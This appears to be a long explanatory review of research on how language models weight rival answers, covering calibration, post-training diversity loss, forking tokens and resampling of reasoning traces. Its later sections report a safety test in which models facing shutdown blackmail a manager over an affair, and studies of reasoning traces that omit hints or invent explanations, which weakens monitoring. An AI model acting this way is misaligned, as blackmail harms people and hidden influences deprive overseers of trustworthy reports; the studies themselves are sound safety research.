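| Count the answers in each group | 0.67 | 0.33 |
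| Add up the per-token averages | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Take the mean of the per-token averages | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Counting has the clearest justification, since it estimates how often the model gives each answer. The per-token average stops long answers from getting tiny weights. Farquhar and colleagues used it in their main method but acknowledge that it has little theoretical support.

### What later training does to the weights

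Most people use models that were trained further after the next-token stage. Developers typically fine-tune a base model on example answers, then train it to favour answers that people or other models preferred, and then apply reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and the version fine-tuned on examples were fairly well calibrated, but the version with preference training was not. Across their tests, models with such later training were usually overconfident.

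Suppose a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and these are also the chances that each is right. If the model is rewarded for correct answers, sampling in those proportions earns the reward 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while always giving the first answer earns it 60 per cent of the time. Training on this reward therefore pushes the first answer's weight towards 1, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to counter this by also rewarding correct answers for agreeing with the model's other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them.

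Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the change stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

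| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

By another measure, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The wording stayed as varied as before or became more varied. On creative writing prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The next-token distribution could therefore show many alternatives even when the model has almost stopped varying what it writes about.

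Reinforcement learning alone removed little diversity, which is evidence that rewards did not cause the whole loss. Karouzos and colleagues instead point to the training examples. The Think model lost most of its diversity when it was trained on reasoning traces from only two other models.

Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, 38 per cent of the decline remained on a set of short programming tasks and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. A narrower distribution can therefore mean that a model has dropped bad answers or good ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes the same point about average token entropy during reinforcement learning, which can fall because errors, redundant phrasing or valid solutions have disappeared.

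The narrowing is common but not universal. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), stories beginning "Once upon a time" varied much less in meaning after instruction training, and those from larger trained models generally varied least. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that output can instead be more varied than the texts it should match, depending on the model and the data. It also traces some of the narrowing to preference training, in which human raters tend to favour conventional answers that base models already give high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. The resulting weights partly reflect the raters' taste.

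### Neurons that adjust confidence

Networks contain something like a temperature control of their own. This complicates the earlier case for studying the distribution at temperature 1, which was that the network itself produces it. Just before the output stage, a step called layer normalisation rescales the hidden state to a standard size. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which add large vectors to the hidden state in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. These vectors barely affect any logit directly, but they make the hidden state larger, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it and the logits move closer together.

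The distribution becomes flatter, but the order of the tokens hardly changes. If an entropy neuron halved the logits after "The test came back", the probability of "negative" would drop from 0.53 to 0.39, as it does at temperature 2, and "negative" would still come first.

Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They studied one GPT-2 neuron on texts that repeat an earlier passage, where the next token is easy to predict. Holding the neuron at its usual level from before the repetition reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70 per cent. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, slightly increasing the model's loss when the leading token is right and preventing a large loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

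They also identified neurons that shift the whole distribution towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. When a model is uncertain, its output tends to resemble those frequencies. In that case, some of a token's probability may reflect how common the token is, regardless of the preceding text.

Next-token training rewards both kinds of adjustment because both reduce the average loss. They make the probabilities better forecasts but harder to read as strengths, because they can change the size of the top candidate's lead without changing the ranking of candidates.

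### Whether any one set of weights measures strength

The best candidate for weights on thoughts is the set of grouped weights from a base model that gives short answers at temperature 1. These weights match success rates, which is an independent reason to prefer them to the alternatives. But this match, called calibration, is an average over many questions and concerns how far to trust an answer. A model could be perfectly calibrated whether it represented its second most likely answer in detail, faintly, or not at all until sampling led there. Reasoning before answering and most training after the base model stage also disturb the match, and current models usually have both.

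The weights also depend on details that seem irrelevant to what a model "thinks" about a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed Llama 2 Chat's answers more than its base model's. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. It is hard to say which of these two levels of confidence would be the strength of the thought that the answer is right.

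A defender of the meaning claim can accept this and make a narrower claim. For a given model, prompt, temperature and grouping rule, each group has a definite weight that anyone can estimate by sampling. Those weights predict errors better than weights on wordings do, and in base models they often match success rates. This is a good reply, and it preserves the useful point that a model's output does contain rival answers with measurable weights.

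A drawback of grouping answers is that the groups depend on what the asker wants to know. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, one gives only the year, 1998, and two give the date 1 October 1998. Their method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. The three samples have an entropy of 0.92 bits for someone who wants the exact date, but zero for someone who wants only the year. In the definitions used by Nakkiran and colleagues, the researcher supplies the grouping function, and a model can be calibrated under one grouping but not another.

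In opinion polls too, the number of camps depends on what the pollster asks, and the shares are still real. But a poll comes with a question, which a long text often lacks. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem with biographies written by GPT-4, where resampling a sentence might produce something about the person's family on one run and their profession on the next. They had to split each biography into separate factual claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measure the entropy of the answers.

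Reasoning traces are even harder to group. Two traces that reach the same result by different methods count as one line of thought if the question is about the result, and as two if it is about the method. Karouzos and colleagues removed the traces and compared only the final answers, so their figures don't show how many ways of reasoning survived the training.

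## Resampling a text to find where its outcome could have changed

Before a model starts to answer a question, several final answers may each have some probability. By the time it finishes, one answer has all of it. The probabilities must therefore shift somewhere in the text, either gradually or at a few tokens. Researchers can find where by cutting the text at different points, having the model continue many times from each point, and counting the final answers. The shares of those answers at a given point form the outcome distribution at that point.

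Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled text at every token to find forking tokens, where a likely alternative would have led to a very different outcome. In one example, a model writes "The current year is" while working out who the British head of state is. The answer will probably be Queen Elizabeth if the next token is "2021" and King Charles if it is "2024".

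### Forking Paths Analysis

The method has four steps:

1. The model writes one text by greedy decoding, called the base path.
2. At each position, the researchers list up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 per cent.
3. They add each listed token to the base path up to that position and have the model write 30 continuations.
4. A second language model reads each continuation and extracts its final answer.

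For a token w at position t, let o(t, w) be the share of continuations that reach each answer. The outcome distribution at t averages these shares, weighting each token by its probability:

o(t) = Σ_w p(w | text before t) × o(t, w)

Suppose "2021" has a probability of 0.7 and "2024" has 0.3. If 27 of the 30 continuations after "2021" name Elizabeth and none after "2024" do, the answer "Elizabeth" has a weight of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

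The published formula also weights each continuation by its probability, which would count that probability twice, as in the weighted vote described earlier. Using the unweighted share of continuations that reach each outcome avoids this.

To look for abrupt changes, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They then used a statistical model to fit straight segments to the resulting curve and estimate how many breaks it contained. They counted a text as having a change point if the estimated probability of one or more breaks was at least 90 per cent.

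This test can miss an important alternative that the base path did not take. They therefore added a survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Here the "hazard" h(t) is the total probability of all the alternatives at position t whose outcome distribution is more than 0.6 away from that of the base token. With two possible answers, a distance of 0.6 means that about 42 percentage points of weight move from one to the other. The survival rate is the chance of getting through the whole text without drawing such a token:

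S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Small hazards add up. If each of 160 tokens has a hazard of 1 per cent, the survival rate is only 20 per cent. (The paper prints the formula as 1 minus the product of the hazards. That is probably a slip, since it would make survival rise with length, and the paper's curves fall.)

### Forks in GPT-3.5's answers

Bigelow and colleagues applied both tests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. Each base path took about a million tokens to analyse, so they used only about 30 questions per task.

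| Task | What the model has to do | Texts with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Follow a coin through described flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
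| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The clearest fork came in the answer to a HotpotQA question involving an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until token 34, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct one. At token 34, where the text names the actress, greedy decoding chose "Mia", and the outcome distribution shifted almost entirely to Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The text then placed her in a film she did not appear in. At the end, the model gave Mia Sara a probability of nearly 100 per cent, although 300 answers sampled from the start had most often named Robin Tunney. The finished text gives no sign that the model usually answered differently.

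Other change points occur where the model writes the answer itself. The outcome could really have changed there, but these points are little evidence about the reasoning before them. In a physics question from MMLU, the model had to write the result of an equation that works out to 8.9. It gave "9" a probability of 54 per cent and "8" 29 per cent, wrote 9.8 and ended with the wrong option. Many LastLetter texts also stayed uncertain until the final answer, which helps explain that task's high rate.

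Some forks came at tokens that look unimportant. In one GSM8K problem, both change points fell on opening brackets that introduced inessential details such as a unit. The probability of a token had almost no correlation with the probability of a change point there, and the slight correlation was positive, so forks were not simply unlikely tokens that sent the model off course.

Bigelow and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5's uncertainty was "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggest. In their comparison with human speech, a person who says "Billy woke up in a hole" when they meant "hotel" will probably correct the slip, but a model might write a story about a hole. One interpretation they offer is that people usually plan what they will say, while language models decide as they go.

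### How much of the movement was noise

If an answer's true share is 50 per cent, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the curve will jump around even where the true share stays the same. The standard error falls to about 3.5 points with 200 continuations and 1.6 with 1,000.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues collected these larger samples in *Forking Fast* (2026). An AI agent, Silico, carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The study used 100 MMLU questions and two 8-billion-parameter models. It resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence, with 200 continuations per branch, or 1,000 for two of the questions. The main dataset came to 1.77 billion tokens.

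With hundreds of samples, the curves became flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, and sharp changes remained only at a few forks. To measure the noise, the study split the 1,000 continuations into separate subsets and compared their outcome distributions. The differences shrank with the square root of the subset size and stayed within 2 per cent of what independent random draws would produce.

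The square-root result mainly confirms that the procedure worked, since independent draws have to behave this way. The more informative finding is that neighbouring positions have nearly the same outcome distribution once the noise is gone. If each token shifted the model towards a different answer, the curves would have stayed jagged however many samples the study collected.

These results make generation look less chaotic than the earlier ones did. Most tokens make little difference to the final answer, and most of the apparent jitter came from small samples. But the sudden collapses still appear in large samples. The second study did not retest GPT-3.5 and covered only multiple-choice questions with fairly short answers, so it is unclear whether the rates in the table will hold up. One of the forks it illustrates for the DeepSeek model is a point after which continuations stop reaching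 any answer, rather than a switch from one answer to another.

The survival rates are harder to defend. Suppose one answer has nearly all the weight, and an alternative token with a probability of 1 per cent would take 42 percentage points away from it. When the model doesn't choose that token, the leading answer gains about 0.4 points. These gains all go in the same direction, so a text with many such alternatives can't have a flat curve. Yet most CoinFlip curves were flat and the task's mean survival rate was 0.20, which would be impossible with exact distributions. Noise in the estimates may explain this, and so may the double weighting, which would let one short continuation outweigh all the others.

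Smooth curves also reduce the number of samples the method needs. Between forks, samples from neighbouring positions measure almost the same thing, so Bigelow and colleagues could find the forks first and then pool the counts in each stretch between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, pooling worked about as well as collecting 3.3 times as many samples. At the largest forks, it was slightly worse than using the raw counts.

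### Forks defined by entropy

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "forking token" for any token that the model drew from a high-entropy distribution. This entropy can be measured without resampling. Among over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME questions, more than half had an entropy below 0.01. The paper calls the top 20 per cent, which were above 0.672, forking tokens. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new step. Low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas.

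Researchers tested whether high-entropy tokens matter by changing the temperature only at some positions. Lowering the temperature at these tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it at the other tokens could produce nonsense.

Their main experiment concerned reinforcement learning. Training of this kind usually scores a whole response as right or wrong and then adjusts the probability of every token in it. Wang and colleagues adjusted only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

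| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training on the other 80 per cent of tokens worked much worse. Wang and colleagues inferred that high-entropy tokens "decide reasoning directions" and account for nearly all the benefit of the training.

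This conclusion needs a comparison with 20 per cent of tokens chosen at random. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. Averaged over four maths and science tests, the model scored 34.4 when trained on all tokens, 34.4 when trained on high-entropy tokens and 33.7 when trained on random ones. On AIME, the hardest test, high-entropy tokens gave a score of 1.8, compared with 5.8 for all tokens and 8.1 for random ones. So at this size, most of the performance from training on a fifth of the tokens does not depend on choosing uncertain ones. Li and colleagues did not run the comparison at 32 billion parameters, where Wang and colleagues found the largest gains.

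### Why the two definitions pick different tokens

As with the answers about the capital of France, high entropy at a token may reflect only a choice of wording. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of a model that splits its probability between "company" and "company's". They replace each high-entropy token with its likely alternatives and keep the token only if enough of the continuations reach a different final answer. In a task about whether two figures in a company report refer to the same fact, this method picked out choices such as those between "2024" and "2023" and between "different" and "consistent".

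Only a small share of uncertain tokens may be important. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used for planning have high entropy, but that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. Many of the rest only vary the phrasing.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, combine the two definitions in a quantity they call the forking value. It is the variance, across possible next tokens, of the chance that the final answer will be correct, and it has two factors:

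forking value = C × κ, with C = 1 − Σ_w p(w)²

C is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, and it can be computed directly from the next-token distribution. κ measures how much the choice of token affects the outcome. It is half the average squared difference in the chance of success when the two draws differ, and estimating it requires sampling continuations of the text.

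Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, so C is 0.5. If both lead to a correct answer 80 per cent of the time, as "company" and "company's" might, κ is 0 and so is the forking value. If one always leads to a correct answer and the other never does, κ is 0.5 and the forking value is 0.25. If those last two tokens instead have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the forking value drops to about 0.05, even though the choice between them affects the answer just as much.

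Zhao and colleagues prove that the forking value is never larger than the entropy (measured with natural logarithms), so a token with almost no entropy can't be a major fork, though a token with high entropy may still have no effect on the answer. They also prove that the forking values along a response add up, on average, to V(1 − V), where V is the chance of a correct answer at the start. For a question that the model gets right half the time, this total is 0.25. A single perfect fork would account for all of it, so major forks have to be rare.

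In Qwen3-8B-Base, C fell steeply from the most uncertain tokens in a response to the least uncertain. Average consequences were roughly level, except in the top 0.25 per cent of tokens, where they were about six times higher. Entropy is therefore a fair guide to where forks tend to be, though it can't show whether a particular uncertain token is one. Zhao and colleagues used these measurements to weight tokens during training. In a single comparison, their method beat the 80/20 method by 4 to 5 points on three maths tests.

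Tokens that the model almost never varies can still affect the outcome if something else changes them. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had the base model Qwen2.5-32B write answers, but took some tokens from a version trained with reinforcement learning, at positions where the two models' distributions clearly differed. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4 per cent, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8 to over 25 per cent, about the trained model's level. When the trained model wrote the answers, about 29 tokens from the base model removed the gain. With a stronger training method, the positions that differed included some where the base model had been confident. Many of the swapped words looked interchangeable to a human reader.

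This is consistent with the result of Zhao and colleagues, which concerns choices a model would make by itself. A token predicted with high confidence is not a fork in the model's own distribution, even if replacing it would change the answer. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) similarly found almost no correlation between a token's entropy and how much removing the token damaged a model's reasoning.

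Researchers have also used entropy to decide which parts of a finished reasoning trace to keep. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on six models by deleting sentences and asking for an answer from what remained. Keeping the sentences with the highest or lowest entropy was generally no better than keeping random ones. When the test removed at least half of the trace from gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, random selection retained 78 to 90 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for high-entropy sentences and 40 to 79 per cent for low-entropy ones.

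### Pooling answers from partial traces

If a reasoning trace goes wrong at a late fork, continuing from an earlier point may still give the correct answer. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) used this to improve accuracy in *Beyond the Last Answer*. They split a greedy reasoning trace at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", had the model finish the problem once from each break, and took the most common answer. In one example, the original trace ended with 50, but most of the continuations gave the correct answer, 96.

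Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Pooling raised accuracy over the original trace's answer by up to 13 points on AIME 2024 and up to 10 on AIME 2025. It lowered accuracy in a few cases, by as much as 7 points. Each competition has 30 problems, so a gain of 13 points is four problems. They also report that they never saw pooling replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which seems to conflict with the decreases.

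The comparison favors pooling because it sets many continuations against a single answer. Comparing pooling with a vote among the same number of fresh traces would have been a stricter test. Fresh traces are also more independent, because continuations from one trace all inherit its early mistakes.

The entropy of the pooled answers was lower on average for problems the original trace had solved correctly, which matches the earlier finding that disagreement between samples predicts errors. Here the disagreement comes from within one trace, so a trace that reads as a single line of argument can pass through points from which the model would often have reached a different answer.

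### What the model would write and what it represents

These experiments support the meaning claim for questions with a definite answer. Resampling can measure the weights on rival answers throughout a text, and large shifts often happen at identifiable tokens. There is less evidence for open-ended writing. The GPT-3.5 study included only one such task, which had two fixed endings and few change points.

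They provide much weaker evidence about the processing claim. As with the regenerated answers in twenty questions, every continuation is a separate run of the model. The outcome distribution before token 34 would be the same whether the network had represented both actresses from the first token or computed the candidates only when the text needed a name. The suggestion that models decide as they go is therefore one possible explanation of forks. A network that carries several candidates forward until sampling picks one would also produce them.

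A flat curve is just as ambiguous, because an outcome can be predictable from the prompt before the network has computed it. A calculator's answer to 17 × 23, for example, is certain before it starts to multiply. Bigelow and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as having "decided" its CoinFlip answers from the beginning because resampling nearly always gave the same result, but that result does not by itself show when the model settled on an answer. Researchers have to examine the hidden states to find out when the network represents one or more answers. They resample whole sentences to test a separate question, whether the reasons written in a trace affect the answer.

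## Resampling a reasoning trace to test the reasons it gives

In one safety test, a model plays an assistant with access to a company's emails. The emails reveal that the company is about to shut the assistant down and that the manager in charge is having an affair. Some models write "My primary goal is survival" in their reasoning trace and then threaten to expose the affair. A single trace can't show whether that sentence led to the blackmail, though a reader will probably assume it did. The model might have made the same threat without writing it.

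Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this by resampling traces sentence by sentence. They argue that one trace is not enough to explain what a reasoning model does, because it is a single draw from a distribution over many possible traces.

### Finding the sentences that matter

The method comes from *Thought Anchors* by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025). They worked with sentences instead of tokens because a sentence often matches one step of reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, giving 20 traces that averaged 144 sentences. They generated 100 continuations at each sentence.

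One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has three digits, and each of the other four 6s takes four. Counting four digits for every 6 gives 20, which is wrong. The trace that reaches 19 starts by working towards 20, and the share of correct continuations falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share jumps.

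Earlier studies measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the trace and forcing an immediate answer. That method misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has not yet done the conversion and still answers wrongly. It also ranks calculations as the most influential kind of sentence. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about an earlier step had more influence than calculations. One explanation is that the calculation follows almost automatically once the plan is in place.

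### Reasons that come back after removal

To score a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues compare two sets of final answers:

importance(S) = D( answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The model generates the replacement by continuing from the point just before S. Sometimes it writes S again in other words, and such a continuation is little help in measuring what S contributed. A second program therefore turns each sentence into a vector and measures how similar the vectors are. Only continuations whose first sentence differs enough from S are counted.

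However, a model that skips an idea in one place often writes it a few sentences later. Suppose that 80 of 100 continuations end in blackmail when S stays. When S is removed, 70 continuations open with a different sentence, and 55 of those (79 per cent) still end in blackmail, so S seems to have no effect. But if the idea returns later in 60 of the 70, the comparison mostly contrasts traces that contain the idea early with traces that contain it late. If only 4 of the remaining 10 end in blackmail, the idea may matter a great deal.

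Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly:

1. They cut the trace just before S and have the model continue.
2. They search the new text for the sentence most similar to S.
3. If it is similar enough to count as the same idea, they cut the text just before it and have the model continue again.
4. They stop when the idea no longer appears.

The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience. Their stricter measure of importance, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never comes back:

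importance++(S) = D( answers when nothing like S appears in the rest of the trace ‖ answers when S stays )

Both measures depend on the similarity threshold. The researchers set it at the median similarity in their data, so about half of all sentence pairs count as different, whatever the sentences are about. Vectors of this kind can also be similar for contradictory sentences, as the earlier tests of short factual answers showed, so "I should threaten him" and "I should not threaten him" might count as the same idea.

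Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, raise two further problems. First, divergence goes up whenever the shares of answers change, even if only between two irrelevant answers, and it doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its final answer or away from it. Second, if the model nearly always writes the same next sentence, few continuations pass the filter and the estimate becomes very noisy. Du and colleagues instead measure how much a step changes the probability of the answer the trace eventually reached, known in reinforcement learning as the step's advantage.

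### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues ran the blackmail scenario on four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They took 20 traces from each model that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, planning or self-preservation.

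Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, taking roughly one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points if there are two equally likely outcomes and the measure uses natural logarithms. Two batches of 100 continuations from the same even split would differ by about 0.01 on average by chance, so these values give no sign of an effect. The values may also be low because many of the outcomes were already close to certain, so that no single sentence could change them much.

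Planning sentences had more influence. An example is the statement that the most direct approach would be to email the manager and threaten to expose the affair. The stricter importance measure revealed this difference between the categories, whereas the ordinary measure had shown little.

That result for planning comes partly from the method, though, because the stricter measure selects continuations by what they contain later. If a model never again proposes a threatening email, it probably doesn't send one either, so removing the plan is close to removing the blackmail. This problem doesn't undermine the self-preservation result, because selecting traces that never mention survival should, if anything, have raised the score.

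The labelling rules also support the self-preservation result, because they put any plan that stressed survival into the self-preservation category, which should have made that category look more influential. But all the evidence comes from variations on one scenario, and the categories depend on a language model's labels.

The experiment shows that writing about survival made little difference to what these models did next. The prospect of a shutdown may still have influenced them, because the emails announcing it stay in the prompt when researchers remove a sentence from the trace, and the model can respond to those emails without stating a wish to survive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it does not settle whether self-preservation is at work in current models.

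### Sentences from the model and sentences from outside

Researchers had often tested whether a trace matters by inserting a sentence into it and seeing whether the answer changed. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences the model produced at the same point. They chose sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. To get the model's own versions, they sampled many next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences were handwritten, came from another model or came from a different trace by the same model.

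The outside sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some cut the rate by 100 per cent. The pattern was the same in a similar scenario where the model could expose someone's secrets to a third party. Macar and colleagues think that models treat a sentence they would not have written as a mistake, and ignore or correct it.

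They also had each insertion classified by how the model responded in the next 128 characters. The table shows the percentage of insertions that the model ignored and the percentage after which it changed its plan. After the rest, it acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: new plan | Maths: ignored | Maths: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
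| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Model's own at that point | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, outside sentences led to a new plan almost as often as the model's own did. The large difference in outcomes must therefore come from later in the trace. In maths, the model ignored its own sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, so its own sentences do not always have an advantage.

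Another possible explanation for the blackmail result is that the model's own sentences worked better because they were more specific. The handwritten sentences were general, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a sentence the model writes in context can refer to the plan it is considering.

Text inserted into a reasoning trace can have very large effects when it is specific. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without inserted text, an expected name such as Einstein appeared in over 99 per cent of answers. They then began the trace with a decision to leave that name out and either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a fairly plausible one. The name appeared in 7 to 14 per cent of answers from two Qwen models, and in 26 or 44 per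 cent of DeepSeek-R1's, depending on the reason.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the name out. When the trace contained the absurd reason, the models mentioned it in 1 to 18 per cent of replies. When it contained the plausible reason, the figure ranged from 14 per cent for the smallest model to 71 per cent for the largest Qwen model. In most other replies, the models made up a different explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields, even though the reason in the trace had changed their answer.

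### Hints that the trace leaves out

The trace can also omit what influenced an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers changed, but their written reasoning never mentioned the bias. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

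Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found higher rates of acknowledgement, from 40 to 90 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 75 per cent, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. But the results depend heavily on the method used to judge the traces. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, 54 per cent of traces counted as acknowledging the hint when a language model was used to check whether they actually relied on it. The figure was 97 per cent with a procedure that first searched for key phrases, such as "professor believes".

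Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which the hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made a DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 continuations from the first sentence of that trace, 100 from the first two sentences, and so on.

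The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, and no single sentence caused most of the change. The model without the hint did not immediately reject the reasoning it received, so no step was obviously absurd. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30 per cent less common in traces written with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that the hint slightly affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step. If so, the trace is real but biased reasoning, and a reader looking for a false statement may not find one.

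*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a rerun on a personal website, gives reason for caution. It found that the original 47 problems contained only 38 different questions. On 28 of them, the full trace raised the original model's probability of giving the hinted answer from 30 to 99 per cent. The same traces also raised the probability in two smaller models, from 29 to 93 per cent in one and from 31 to 77 per cent in the other.

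The rerun also gave the smaller models traces in which the original model had reached the correct answer without a hint. These raised the probability of the correct answer by about as much as in the hint experiment, from 33 to 91 per cent and from 36 to 84 per cent. A trace seems to make a model more likely to give whatever answer the trace was leading to, whether or not a hint influenced it. Since the traces in the hint experiment all ended in the hinted answer, the probability of that answer had to rise at some point.

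The gradual rise is more informative, but it may not be specific to hints either. Du and colleagues studied a small Qwen model without hints. In its reasoning mode, it reached wrong answers by a gradual rise in 59 per cent of cases and by a sudden one in 24 per cent.

### An influence that works through the trace without appearing in it

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two ways that something in a prompt can affect an answer, either through the trace or by a shortcut that bypasses it. When a hint affects the answer but the trace doesn't mention it, a common explanation is that the model took the shortcut and used the trace to justify an answer it already had. If so, this shouldn't happen on questions that the model can't answer without a trace.

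Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with medical cases. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using details such as age, sex and laboratory values. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis if it had to answer immediately. For each detail, they sampled at least 1,000 traces with it in the prompt and 1,000 without it, and calculated

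R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

where p is the probability of the correct diagnosis. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time with a detail and 45 per cent without it, R is 0.25. This means that the detail must have influenced at least a quarter of the correct answers. The true share could be higher, because the detail may also have played a part in answers that the model could have reached without it.

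By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers in the cases where it had a clear effect, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning traces almost never used either detail. A language model made these judgments and matched human labels about 95 per cent of the time on this task.

Bürger and colleagues then checked for the shortcut. They took traces written without the detail and found the point where the model's preferred answer stopped changing. They added the detail to the prompt, left the trace unchanged, and had the model answer from that point. This produced only 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore depended on the detail being present while the model wrote the trace.

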